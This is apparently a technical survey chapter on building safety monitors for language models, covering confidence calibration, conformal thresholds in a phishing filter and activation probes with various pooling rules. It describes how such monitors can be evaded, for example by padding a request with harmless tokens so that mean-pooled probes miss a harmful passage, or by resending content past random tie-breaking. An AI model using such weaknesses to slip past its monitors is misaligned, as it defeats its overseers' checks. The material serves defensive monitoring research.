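In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. They then showed each model its own answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right, on a ten-class scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". On average, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Isotonic regression, fitted on separate questions, cut this gap to between 0.5 and 3.2 points.

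That is excellent probability calibration, but the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was only 0.53 to 0.60, and rescaling the numbers doesn't improve the AUROC. Both can be true because the models were right on 55% to 68% of the questions, so giving every answer a score of about 0.6 would come close to perfect probability calibration. Confidence computed from the probabilities the models gave to the answer options had a higher AUROC, between 0.63 and 0.75.

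### The cost of coarse scores in an email filter

In their phishing study, Bista and colleagues measured the harm done by coarse scores. Besides BERT, they tested two general-purpose language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, by giving them the subject and body of each email and asking for a probability of phishing. Both models are old by now, since GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 a year later.

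Across the 39,935 emails, BERT produced 1,176 distinct scores, while Claude produced 11 and GPT-4o produced 10. Neither Claude nor GPT-4o gave a score between 0.3 and 0.7, where one would expect to find the emails that a monitor should abstain on.

Bista and colleagues then set thresholds for a 1% false-flag rate in four ways. They used the validation emails to set an ordinary threshold on the raw scores, another after temperature scaling, and a third after isotonic regression. They set the fourth, a conformal threshold, using the 2,000 legitimate calibration emails. The test set contained 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted emails.

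| Score | Threshold | False-flag rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary, or after temperature scaling | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | After isotonic regression | 1.3% | 99.7% |
| BERT | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary, or after either rescaling | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary, or after either rescaling | 1.5% | 88.7% |
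| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold kept the false-flag rate under 1% for all three scores. BERT lost almost no detections, but GPT-4o lost a third of them, and its false-flag rate was a tenth of what the company had been willing to accept. Bista and colleagues conclude that they would reject GPT-4o's score for a 1% target.

The effect is easier to see when the target changes. Each cell below gives the detection rate with the conformal threshold, and then the false-flag rate on the test emails.

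| Target | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8% / 0.1% | 4.0% / 0.0% | 56.4% / 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 99.2% / 0.3% | 72.9% / 0.2% | 56.4% / 0.1% |
| 1% | 99.5% / 0.6% | 87.5% / 0.8% | 56.4% / 0.1% |
| 5% | 99.9% / 5.2% | 87.5% / 0.8% | 88.7% / 1.5% |
| 10% | 100% / 9.7% | 97.0% / 6.0% | 95.3% / 6.7% |

With GPT-4o, raising the target false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% would not detect any more phishing, and with Claude, neither would raising it from 1% to 5%. A target of 2% would probably have been enough to bring GPT-4o's detection rate up to 88.7%, since the next possible rule flagged 1.5% of the legitimate test emails. A company that uses a coarse score should therefore check on its validation data which false-positive rates the score can produce, and choose its target accordingly. It has to do this before it looks at the calibration set, because the guarantee no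 longer holds if the target is chosen to fit the calibration scores.

We can't attribute the whole gap between BERT and the other two models to coarseness, because BERT had trained on emails from the same collections, while Claude and GPT-4o had no training for the task. The test may also have been easy, since a simple classifier could identify an email's collection with 97.7% accuracy, and some collections contained only unwanted emails. The flat stretches in the table appear within a single model's scores, so they don't depend on this comparison.

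Joining the published pairs of rates with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.98 for Claude and about 0.97 for GPT-4o, so weak ranking was not the problem here.

### Why the ordinary threshold missed its target

Bista and colleagues attribute Claude's false-flag rate of 4.0% with the ordinary threshold to the coarseness of its scores. Because the scores take only eleven values, rescaling leaves the threshold between the same two scores, so the rescaled thresholds flag the same emails as the ordinary one. This doesn't explain why all the thresholds miss the target by a factor of four. Temperature scaling also changed nothing for BERT, so it can have no effect even when the score isn't coarse.

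The method, as described, picks a threshold that flags at most 1% of the legitimate validation emails, which is 17 of the 1,705. If the true false-flag rate were 4%, we would expect about 68 flags, and the probability of seeing 17 or fewer would be less than one in a billion. Bad luck with the validation sample is therefore not a plausible explanation. Either the validation emails differed from the test emails, or the threshold never met the 1% target on the validation emails.

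Some of the published rates bear on the first possibility. Even at a 5% target, the conformal rule's threshold stayed above Claude's ordinary one, so at least 100 of the 2,000 calibration emails (5%) scored at or above the ordinary threshold, compared with 4% of the test emails. Chance would only occasionally produce a gap this large, so those two sets may differ slightly. But the validation emails would have to differ from both by a factor of four or five. BERT's ordinary threshold came from the same validation emails and transferred well.

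The handling of ties fits the results much better. Suppose the code found the score at the 99th percentile of the legitimate validation emails and flagged every email with that score or a higher one. This would matter little with BERT, because few emails share a score. With Claude, however, no threshold gives a false-flag rate between 0.8% and 4.0% on the test emails, and with GPT-4o none gives a rate between 0.1% and 1.5%. Both gaps include 1%. Flagging the tied emails gives 4.0% and 1.5%, which are the rates for the ordinary threshold, while leaving them out gives 0.8% and 0.1%, which are the conformal rates.

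This is an inference from the published numbers, which could be checked against the study's public code. If it is right, most of the improvement for Claude came from using a strict inequality, and a developer could have made that improvement using the validation emails, without a conformal method. The conformal method would still add its guarantee, and its p-value formula handles ties correctly by default.

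### Averaging several answers, or breaking ties at random

One remedy is to ask the model several times and average the replies. Language models normally pick each word with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. For their main results, Bista and colleagues used scores from GPT-4o with this randomness turned off. They then scored the emails again with it turned on, once using a single reply per email and once using the average of three.

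| GPT-4o's score | Distinct values | False-flag rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 10 | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| One random reply | 33 | 0.5% | 28.5% |
| Average of three random replies | 105 | 0.5% | 73.2% |

All three rows use a conformal threshold with a 1% target. In the middle row, the score from a single random reply took more than three times as many distinct values as the deterministic score but detected half as much phishing, so the number of distinct values isn't enough to judge a score. The fair comparison for a company is between the deterministic score and the average, which raised detection from 56.4% to 73.2% at three times the cost.

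Some of the gain from averaging may come from a better ranking, because random errors in the three replies partly cancel out. Averaging also preserves the conformal guarantee if the company fixes the number of replies and the temperature before calibration. With the ordinary threshold, the averaged score still had a false-positive rate of 1.9%, above the target.

The other remedy is the random tie-breaking mentioned earlier. If $G$ calibration scores are higher than the new email's score and $E$ are equal to it, the p-value becomes

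$$p=\frac{G+U(E+1)}{n+1},$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that the monitor draws for each email. Over 100 repetitions, GPT-4o's detection rate averaged 80.0% and its false-flag rate 1.1%, which is within chance of the target. Claude's detection rate rose only from 87.5% to 88.1%, because its deterministic rule was already close to 1%.

The random number made the verdicts considerably less consistent. For GPT-4o, 17.2% of the verdicts on test emails depended on it, and two repetitions disagreed on 7.0% of the emails. For Claude, the figures were 4.7% and 0.7%. The 17.2% and 4.7% match the shares of test emails that the ordinary threshold flagged and the conformal threshold did not, which is further evidence that the two rules differ by a single score value.

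The detection rates imply that GPT-4o's monitor flagged an email with the tied score about 73% of the time, so someone who can send the same phishing email repeatedly would soon get one through. The company could compute $U$ from the email's text so that identical emails always get the same verdict, but changing one word would then produce a new draw. Random tie-breaking is therefore better suited to sorting harmless traffic than to stopping an adversary.

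### Answers that pile up near 100

The email scores were estimates of whether a text was phishing. Models do worse at rating their confidence in their own answers, a rating that a monitor might use to decide when to abstain. Most of the evidence comes from exam and trivia questions, so it applies to verdicts about harm only by analogy.

In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) proposes a test to run before relying on a model's stated confidence. The test counts confidence at or above a cut point, such as 50, as high. A model fails if it has high confidence in at least 95% of its wrong answers, provided there are enough wrong answers to be fairly sure that the true share is above 90%. It also fails if it has low confidence in at least half of its right answers, again with a statistical margin, or if its confidence is reliably higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A model that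 avoids these failures passes if its confidence measurably tracks correctness. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

Cacioli applied the test to 33 models that had answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and to 20 models with a second sample of 500 questions. The 20 include much newer models than those in the email study, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He also reanalysed published answers from 11 older models on ten benchmarks, a total of 110 model-benchmark combinations.

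| Data | Fail at cut point 50 | Pass at cut points of 90 to 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 models, up to 1,500 questions | 24 | 28 to 29 |
| 20 models, up to 500 questions | 9 (7 more undecided) | 14 to 15 |
| 110 combinations of model and benchmark | 94 | about half |

The result depends so strongly on the cut point because most stated confidences are high. The median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions in the larger sample and 93% in the smaller one. At a cut point of 50, hardly any answers count as uncertain. At 100, many models fail because too many answers do, including most of their right ones.

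Models fail at a cut point of 50 mostly because their stated confidence is inflated, and a calibrated threshold would correct for this by moving up to a value that splits the answers. How much this helps depends on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which varies widely between models. AUROC for this ranking ranged from 0.50 to 0.81 in the larger sample, with a mean of 0.70, and from 0.50 to 0.84 in the smaller one. Gemma 3 1B stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions. Gemma 3 12B passed at a cut point of 95 in both samples with an AUROC of about 0.5, so a pass means little more than that confidence and correctness are not completely unrelated. Cacioli also notes that trying six cut points gives a useless score six chances to pass, and he recommends choosing one in advance.

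Results from one way of asking a model for its confidence don't carry over to another. When it had to keep or withdraw each answer, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct ones, so that choice is useless as a filter. Yet its stated confidence on MMLU was among the more informative, with an AUROC of 0.77 in the larger sample. Across 20 models, how well the keep-or-withdraw choice tracked correctness was almost unrelated to how well stated confidence did (rank correlation −0.07).

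These figures come from the second version of the paper, which withdraws several claims from the first. One was that DeepSeek-R1 was more confident when it was wrong. The model had declined to answer 71 questions, and the software had recorded these as confident errors. For GPT-oss-120B, the software had entered a confidence of 50 for the 980 of 1,500 answers in which it found no number. A monitor can go wrong in the same way. If a harmful request makes the model refuse to give a number and the software enters a low default score, the monitor clears the request.

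Small models do especially badly. In a preregistered study, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 trivia questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95 or more on 91.7% of their answers, and two of them never went below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. All seven failed the first version of the test at a cut point of 50, but that version failed any model with more than 95% of its answers on one side of the cut point. The corrected version drops this rule, and at least one of the seven would narrowly avoid failing it.

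These models' stated confidence did carry some information about errors, since questions that more of the models got wrong received lower confidence on average (a correlation of 0.50). Cacioli tried to recover more of this information by offering ten verbal categories instead of a number, but the new prompt interfered with answering the questions, and accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models.

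Hedging phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely that" are no better as a score. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) allowed each phrase to mean something different for each model. They estimated a model's actual confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates over all the sentences in which the model used the phrase.

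Across 13 models and 11 data sets, a model's average confidence differed little from phrase to phrase and shifted from one task to the next. A phrase's average from one task differed from the model's confidence in individual sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same task, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other tasks. Much of the apparent stability in the phrases' order across tasks came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it didn't fall for every model. For a monitor, such phrases come close to a score with only two values, hedged and unhedged.

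### Evidence in favour of stated confidence

Some studies are more encouraging. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini more than 14,000 factual questions, using four differently worded prompts and four scales (0 to 1, 0 to 20, 0 to 100, and percentages). The stated confidence behaved similarly each time. Its correlation with the average probability of the words in the answer was about 0.54, and it was no worse calibrated than the word probabilities, but both missed the actual accuracy by around 40 percentage points.

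Zong and colleagues may have found stability because they kept the structure of their prompt and changed only the wording and the scale. In the older models' answers, Cacioli found that the share of failures at a cut point of 90 varied from 19% to 60% across 17 ways of prompting. Rewording a prompt therefore seems fairly safe, but a different method of asking seems to produce a different score.

Zong and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence can help a system decide which questions to answer. When GPT-5 mini answered almost everything, 53% of its answers were wrong. When the system kept only the 56% of questions with the highest stated confidence, 32% were wrong. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of wrong answers fell from 44% to 33% when the system kept 71% of questions. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 68% to 57% when the system kept 45%. Selecting the same share of questions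 by word probabilities did slightly worse, with 61% wrong. The providers' APIs for the other two models did not support this comparison, so stated confidence was the practical choice. The fall from 53% to 32% is a real improvement, but it is far short of what a company needs to flag only 1% of harmless requests.

In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence and the confidence computed from answer probabilities had a correlation of only 0.32 to 0.43, so they don't measure the same thing. When the models later had the option not to answer, each measure helped to predict which questions they would skip, even after accounting for the other. This shows that stated confidence reflects something that affects the model's behaviour, but not that adding it to the answer probabilities would help a monitor catch more errors.

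### When stated confidence is usable

Stated confidence is easiest to justify when a company has only API access and few labelled examples of harm. The company can still set a valid threshold from harmless cases alone, as the email study did with Claude. Before relying on the score, it should measure the detection rate on whatever harmful cases it has, and drop the score if that rate is too low at the target false-positive rate. If the budget allows, it should average the stated confidence over several replies.

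A higher target false-positive rate also helps. At a 10% target, Claude's conformal threshold caught 97% of the unwanted emails and GPT-4o's caught 95%. A 10% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking emails automatically, but it may be acceptable if a flag only sends the email to a second, more expensive check.

A company with labelled cases of both kinds can train a simple classifier on the stated number together with word probabilities (if the API returns them) or features of the request. The classifier can learn how much weight to give the number, and a finer input will break up many of the ties. The low correlation that Kumaran and colleagues found suggests that combining inputs may help, but the company would have to test this on its own data. With access to the model's internals, it could also train a linear probe and skip the stated number. In one of the four models,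 the internal activations predicted both kinds of confidence but were only modestly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong (an AUROC of 0.59).

In all these cases, the prompt, the scale, the temperature, the number of replies and the rule for replies without a number affect which requests score highest, so the company has to freeze them along with the model. If the company uses the model through an API, an update by the provider also changes the score, so the company should request a specific model version where the provider offers one.

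## Linear probes and selective heads as the source of the score

A company that runs its own language model can train a small classifier to produce the monitor's score from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it reads a request. The company then doesn't need to ask the model for a score.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, usually with several thousand entries. The vector depends on the token and the text before it, so "poison" gets a different vector after "the antidote to this" than after "how to hide the". If harmful requests tend to shift these vectors in one direction, a linear classifier called a linear probe can measure how far a new request's vectors lie in that direction.

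### Building a probe

The company builds the probe from its training set in four steps.

1. Choose a layer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise requests in which a lot is at stake, such as medical emergencies. They compared layers by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the training data and tests on the rest, and chose layer 31 of 80. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found that early layers did poorly, while the choice between middle and late layers depended on the task.
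2. Pool over tokens. A request has one vector for each token, but the monitor needs a single score, so the company has to average the tokens or combine them in some other way.
3. Fit a regularised logistic regression. If $\bar x_i$ is the pooled vector of training request $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for harmful requests and $-1$ for harmless ones, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot\bar x_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

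4. Use $z=w\cdot\bar x+b$, called the logit, as the score of a new request.

The last term in the formula penalises large weights. A probe with thousands of weights can often separate a few hundred training requests perfectly by chance, and without the penalty its weights would then grow without limit. The company also chooses the size of the penalty, $\lambda$, by cross-validation. It then freezes the probe and calibrates the threshold on fresh harmless requests, as with any other score.

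Many probes pass the logit through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, to get a number between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the order of the requests, but it can create ties. In 32-bit floating point, every logit above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so it is safer to set the threshold on the logit.

### A short harmful passage in a long text

Suppose a model has only three numbers per vector, and the fitted probe has weights $w=(2,-1,0)$ and $b=-1$. The third weight is zero because the third number was no different in harmful and harmless training requests. A new request has four tokens:

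| Token | Vector $x_j$ | Score $z_j=w\cdot x_j+b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 3) | −2 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1, −1) | −1 |
| 3 | (3, 0, 2) | 5 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | −2 |

Only the third token looks harmful. The request's score and the effect of adding harmless text both depend on the pooling rule. The last three columns below give the score of the four-token request, and then its score after someone adds copies of token 4 to the end.

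| Pooling | Formula | 4 tokens | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac1n\sum_j z_j$ | 0.0 | −1.92 | −2.00 |
| Moving average | $\max_j m_j$, where $m_j=\frac12 z_j+\frac12 m_{j-1}$ and $m_0=0$ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Attention | $\sum_j e^{q\cdot x_j}z_j\,/\,\sum_j e^{q\cdot x_j}$ | 4.0 | −0.81 | −1.99 |
| Maximum | $\max_j z_j$ | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Mean pooling dilutes the harmful token until it no longer affects the score. Attention pooling learns a second vector, $q$, which gives some tokens more weight than others. With $q=(1,0,0)$, the harmful token gets twenty times the weight of token 4. This is enough in a short request, but thousands of harmless tokens still outweigh it. The maximum isn't diluted by length, but any single stray token can raise it. The moving average is a compromise, since one token that scores 5 raises it only to 2, while three in a row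 would raise it to 4.25.

Taking the maximum token score also causes more false flags on longer texts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens but 59% of those with 900,000.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) saw both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used short prompts to train probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and to set the thresholds, then tested the probes on prompts padded with computer code. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

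| Pooling | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, with weights trained for attention | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within a sliding window of ten tokens, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The last three probes are not strictly linear, because a small neural network transforms each vector first. The paper describes attention pooling as prone to flagging too many long prompts, but in these results it flagged too few. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its misses to 1.3%, with 1.2% of harmless prompts flagged, but took 22 times as much compute.

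Part of the 44% comes from the threshold. Calibrating it on long harmless prompts would bring the 44% down to the target rate, though the mean probe would probably detect fewer attacks. The probe's main problem is its score, because averaging gives a long harmless prompt almost the same score as that prompt with one harmful sentence added.

Mean pooling does well when the whole text matters. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention and mean pooling were among the best methods and performed similarly, while a probe on only the last token did consistently poorly. Scoring every token before averaging, as in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), also produces a heat map that shows a reviewer which words raised the score.

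### Why probes suit strict thresholds

A probe adds up thousands of products, so two different requests rarely get the same score. With 999 harmless requests, the company can usually set the threshold at any rank, without the large jumps that coarse stated confidence produced in the email filter.

The probe also needs little extra computation because the model already produces the activations while reading the request. Gao found that recording one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model caused no noticeable delay for single requests and a 0.07% delay for batches of eight. These figures leave out the probe's own calculation, which is small for a linear probe. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a million times less computation than monitors built from separate language models. This makes it practical for a company to score every request, as well as the tens of thousands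 of harmless requests that calibration may require when the target false-flag rate is very low.

Fine-grained scores allow a strict threshold, but they don't ensure that harmful requests score above it. McKenzie and colleagues found that, at a false-flag rate of 1%, the best probe they tested detected 43% of high-stakes requests, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor. They conclude that neither should block users on its own and suggest using the probe as a first filter at a much higher false-flag rate.

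### Why the sigmoid output is not a probability of harm

A sigmoid output of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the request is harmful only if the probe is well fitted and harm is as common in use as in the training data. Developers often train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. In such a set, an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of real requests are harmful, the odds become $9\times0.02/0.98=0.18$, a probability of about 16%.

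The company could correct for this if it knew how common harm was, but other errors would remain. The penalty on large weights pulls the outputs towards the middle, overfitting pushes them towards 0 and 1, and new kinds of requests can shift them either way. Ashok and May found that probes on the first few tokens of a question were barely more accurate than guessing, yet slightly more confident than probes on the last tokens.

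Training a probe for probability calibration helps, though not on every new kind of data. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a language model's verdict on another model's answer was right. They trained the probes to minimise the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one). On questions like those in training, the probe's predicted probabilities for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge differed from the judge's actual accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 13.1 points for the judge's stated confidence.

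The probes also beat stated confidence for all six judges in the main comparison on JudgeBench, a difficult set of new questions, but did worse for all six on RewardBench, an easier set. One judge's stated confidence was off by 0.7 points there and its probe by 19. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probes were too cautious on easy questions, while the judges' usual overconfidence happened to match their high accuracy. A calibrated threshold would correct for this caution, as it does for inflated confidence, if the cases stayed in the same order.

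### Is the request harmful, or is the verdict right?

A harm probe is trained on requests labelled harmful or harmless, and a high score is a reason to flag the request. A correctness probe is instead trained on judges' past verdicts labelled right or wrong, so a high score means the verdict is probably right, whether it was "harmful" or "harmless".

The company therefore can't calibrate a flag threshold on a correctness probe's scores alone. It can instead set a request's score to the probe's confidence if the verdict is "harmful" and to zero if the verdict is "harmless", then calibrate the threshold on harmless requests as usual. The monitor then flags a request only if the verdict is "harmful" and the probe's confidence in that verdict is high enough.

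Both kinds of probe leave the underlying model unchanged. A selective head, by contrast, is an extra output trained alongside the classifier to decide whether to issue a verdict. Training them together lets the two adapt to each other, and the classifier can specialize in the cases it will decide.

### SelectiveNet

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trains a selective head for image classification and compares the idea to an exam in which students may choose five questions out of ten. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics can do better than one who tries to cover all ten.

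SelectiveNet has one shared network with three outputs: a prediction $f(x)$, a selection value $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and a second prediction $h(x)$ that is used only in training. For $m$ training cases and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is, the coverage and selective risk are

$$\hat\phi=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} g(x_i),\qquad \hat r=\frac{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\,g(x_i)}{\hat\phi}.$$

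The aim is to make the selective risk as low as possible while keeping coverage at or above a target $c$. With the settings that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac12\left[\hat r+32\,\max(0,\,c-\hat\phi)^2\right]+\frac12\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

The squared term penalises coverage below the target. If the target is 80% and coverage is 70%, the penalty is $32\times0.1^2=0.32$. Without this penalty, the network could lower its risk by deciding only a few easy cases. The last term makes the network learn from every case. Otherwise, it might settle on the wrong cases before it had learned any useful features.

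On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.86% when it labelled 80% of the images, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network that abstained when its highest class probability was low. When the networks labelled 95% of the images, the error rates were 4.16% and 4.55%.

The training penalty doesn't set coverage exactly. With a target of 75%, the network classified 80% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by computing a new threshold for $g(x)$ from a separate set of images. These images didn't need labels because coverage doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right.

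The loss has no term for the false-flag rate either. A monitor trained with ordinary classification loss could still learn to clear every request when harm is rare. The company would need to give missed harm more weight in training and then calibrate the flag threshold on harmless requests.

Joint training may not improve a language model's decisions about when to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares models trained to abstain with models whose abstention comes from a threshold applied afterwards. The trained models' apparent advantage came largely from answering questions better rather than from choosing better when to abstain. Earlier work on image classifiers reached a similar conclusion, according to the paper.

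Work in 2025 and 2026 on activations has mostly trained separate probes instead of a SelectiveNet-style head. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), for instance, combines a confidence estimate from activations with a rule for choosing to answer or abstain, whichever has the lower expected loss. Together they serve as the selection function.

### Probes that predict what a model will do

Ashok and May used probes to predict a model's behaviour before it wrote anything. In their main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to explain its reasoning before answering. A linear probe on layer 18 of 32 read only the last token of the question and predicted which answer the model would give. If the probe was confident, the system returned its prediction and skipped the explanation. Otherwise, the model answered as usual.

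The experiment covered 27 data sets of multiple-choice questions, sentiment, news topics, toxic comments and fact-checking. The system needed 65% less computation per answer on average. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on average and fell by at most 1.3 points on any data set. It did not fall much because the probe's wrong predictions tended to be on questions that the model would also have got wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, which had two options each, the probe was confident enough to predict 37% of the answers on average.

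When Ashok and May trained and calibrated the probes without any data from the test data set, the savings rose to 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average. They ran this second test only on the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks.

They also tried the probes as an early warning system. The test most similar to a safety monitor used WildJailbreak, a collection of harmless and malicious prompts, with the model instructed to refuse the malicious ones. For 83% of the prompts, the probe predicted whether the model would refuse, and more than 90% of these predictions were right. A prediction counted as right if it matched what the model did, even when the model complied with a malicious request.

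Coverage was lower for other behaviours. On two question sets that included unanswerable questions, the probe covered 15% and 44% of the questions when predicting whether the model would decline to answer, and again more than 90% of its predictions were right. When the model had to answer in JSON, the probe predicted failures to follow the format on two data sets, with at least 84% of its predictions right, but it covered as few as 8% of the cases in one of them. It abstained on every case in a third data set. Coverage was typically about 4% for predicting whether an answer would be low in confidence.

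The probes performed close to chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. They also did worse when the model went on to write a long output. They improved with model size, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and often needed fewer than 1,000 training examples.

The threshold Ashok and May used doesn't provide the provable guarantee they claim for their predictions. It is the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the confident predictions on the validation data are right. This makes no allowance for chance, so their accuracy on new data can fall below 90%, as it did for the JSON task. The standard conformal rule, which the paper also presents, wouldn't guarantee 90% accuracy among the predictions the probe issues either, because it controls set coverage over all cases, including those with an empty prediction set. The results still show that the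 probe's confidence is useful for choosing which cases to predict.

### Probes compared with entropy and token probability

A monitor can also use the probabilities that a language model gives to its possible outputs to decide when to abstain. Token probability is the probability of the token that the model chose. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options, and is zero if one option gets all the probability. To compute semantic entropy, the system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures the entropy over the groups.

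*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe on the activations from the question. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, their AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones were as follows.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
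| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither score was best for every model. With Qwen, many answers, including wrong ones, had a semantic entropy of zero because every sample meant the same thing. No threshold on semantic entropy can separate the wrong answers in this group from the right ones, but the probe gave them different scores.

A logistic regression on both scores usually did better than either score alone. On biomedical questions, Ministral had to abstain on nearly everything to get its error rate below 15% using entropy alone, but not using the combined score. The main exception was semantic entropy on the hardest set of medical questions, where adding the probe didn't reliably bring the error rate closer to its target. Phillips and colleagues note that the combination slightly overestimates the probe's reliability because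 they trained both on the same data.

These probes did far better than the ones Ashok and May trained to predict wrong answers. The type of question may partly explain the difference. In open trivia, the activations may show whether the model recognises the subject, whereas multiple-choice questions always include a plausible answer to pick. Kumaran and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions and also found only a weak signal in the activations.

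In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found a useful signal for multiple-choice questions in how the activations changed from layer to layer. Their probe combines the token probability with eleven measurements of this path, such as how sharply it turns and how directly it reaches its end. The probe had a lower selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, than token probability alone in 41 of the 45 combinations of nine models and five tasks.

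The size of the improvement varied widely. When Llama 3.3 70B had to choose the right summary of a document, the average risk fell from 30.3% to 10.1%. For Qwen2.5 14B on general knowledge questions, it fell by only 0.2 points. The probe includes token probability as an input, so the results show that activations add something to token probability, not that they could replace it. Eusebi and colleagues gave right and wrong answers equal total weight in training, so the probe's sigmoid output doesn't estimate the actual error rate.

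Which score works better also depends on the kind of error. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a probe with the entropy of the first answer token. Over all questions, the probe had a higher AUROC than entropy for a Llama and a Gemma model and matched it for a Qwen model. Entropy was better at telling uncertain errors from confident ones. A company with access to both scores should therefore test a combination before choosing one.

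### What activations can't add

A probe can't use any information that is missing from the text the model has read. Let $O$ be that text, $A$ the activations and $Y$ whether the request is harmful. With fixed weights, the model computes $A=F(O)$, so the same text always gives the same activations. Gao states the consequence as

$$I(Y;A\mid O)=0,$$

which means that for someone who already knows $O$, learning $A$ gives no further information about $Y$. The proof takes one line: any rule $k(A)$ that uses the activations is also a rule $k(F(O))$ that uses the text. A reader with unlimited ability and computing power could run the model and calculate the activations, so the best possible monitor of the text is at least as good as the best possible probe.

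This holds only if the probe and the text monitor work from the same text. If the model's input includes a system prompt or document that the text monitor doesn't get, the probe can have an advantage just from the extra information. A probe also can't tell the nurse from the poisoner if their conversations are identical.

A probe can still outperform real text classifiers because their capabilities are limited. For example, a harmful request written in a simple cipher contains everything needed to recognise it as harmful, but a classifier that counts words would first have to learn to decode it. If the language model has already learned to decode the cipher from its own, much larger training data, its activations may represent the request's meaning in a form that a linear probe can use after a few hundred examples.

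In one example from Gao's results, two monitors predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. The text monitor used word features and three forecasts from a separate 14-billion-parameter model. At thresholds set for a 5% false-flag rate, the text monitor detected 61% of refusals and flagged 4.7% of the other requests, while the activation probe detected 72% and flagged 1.8%. The probe had the advantage of reading the model whose behaviour it was predicting.

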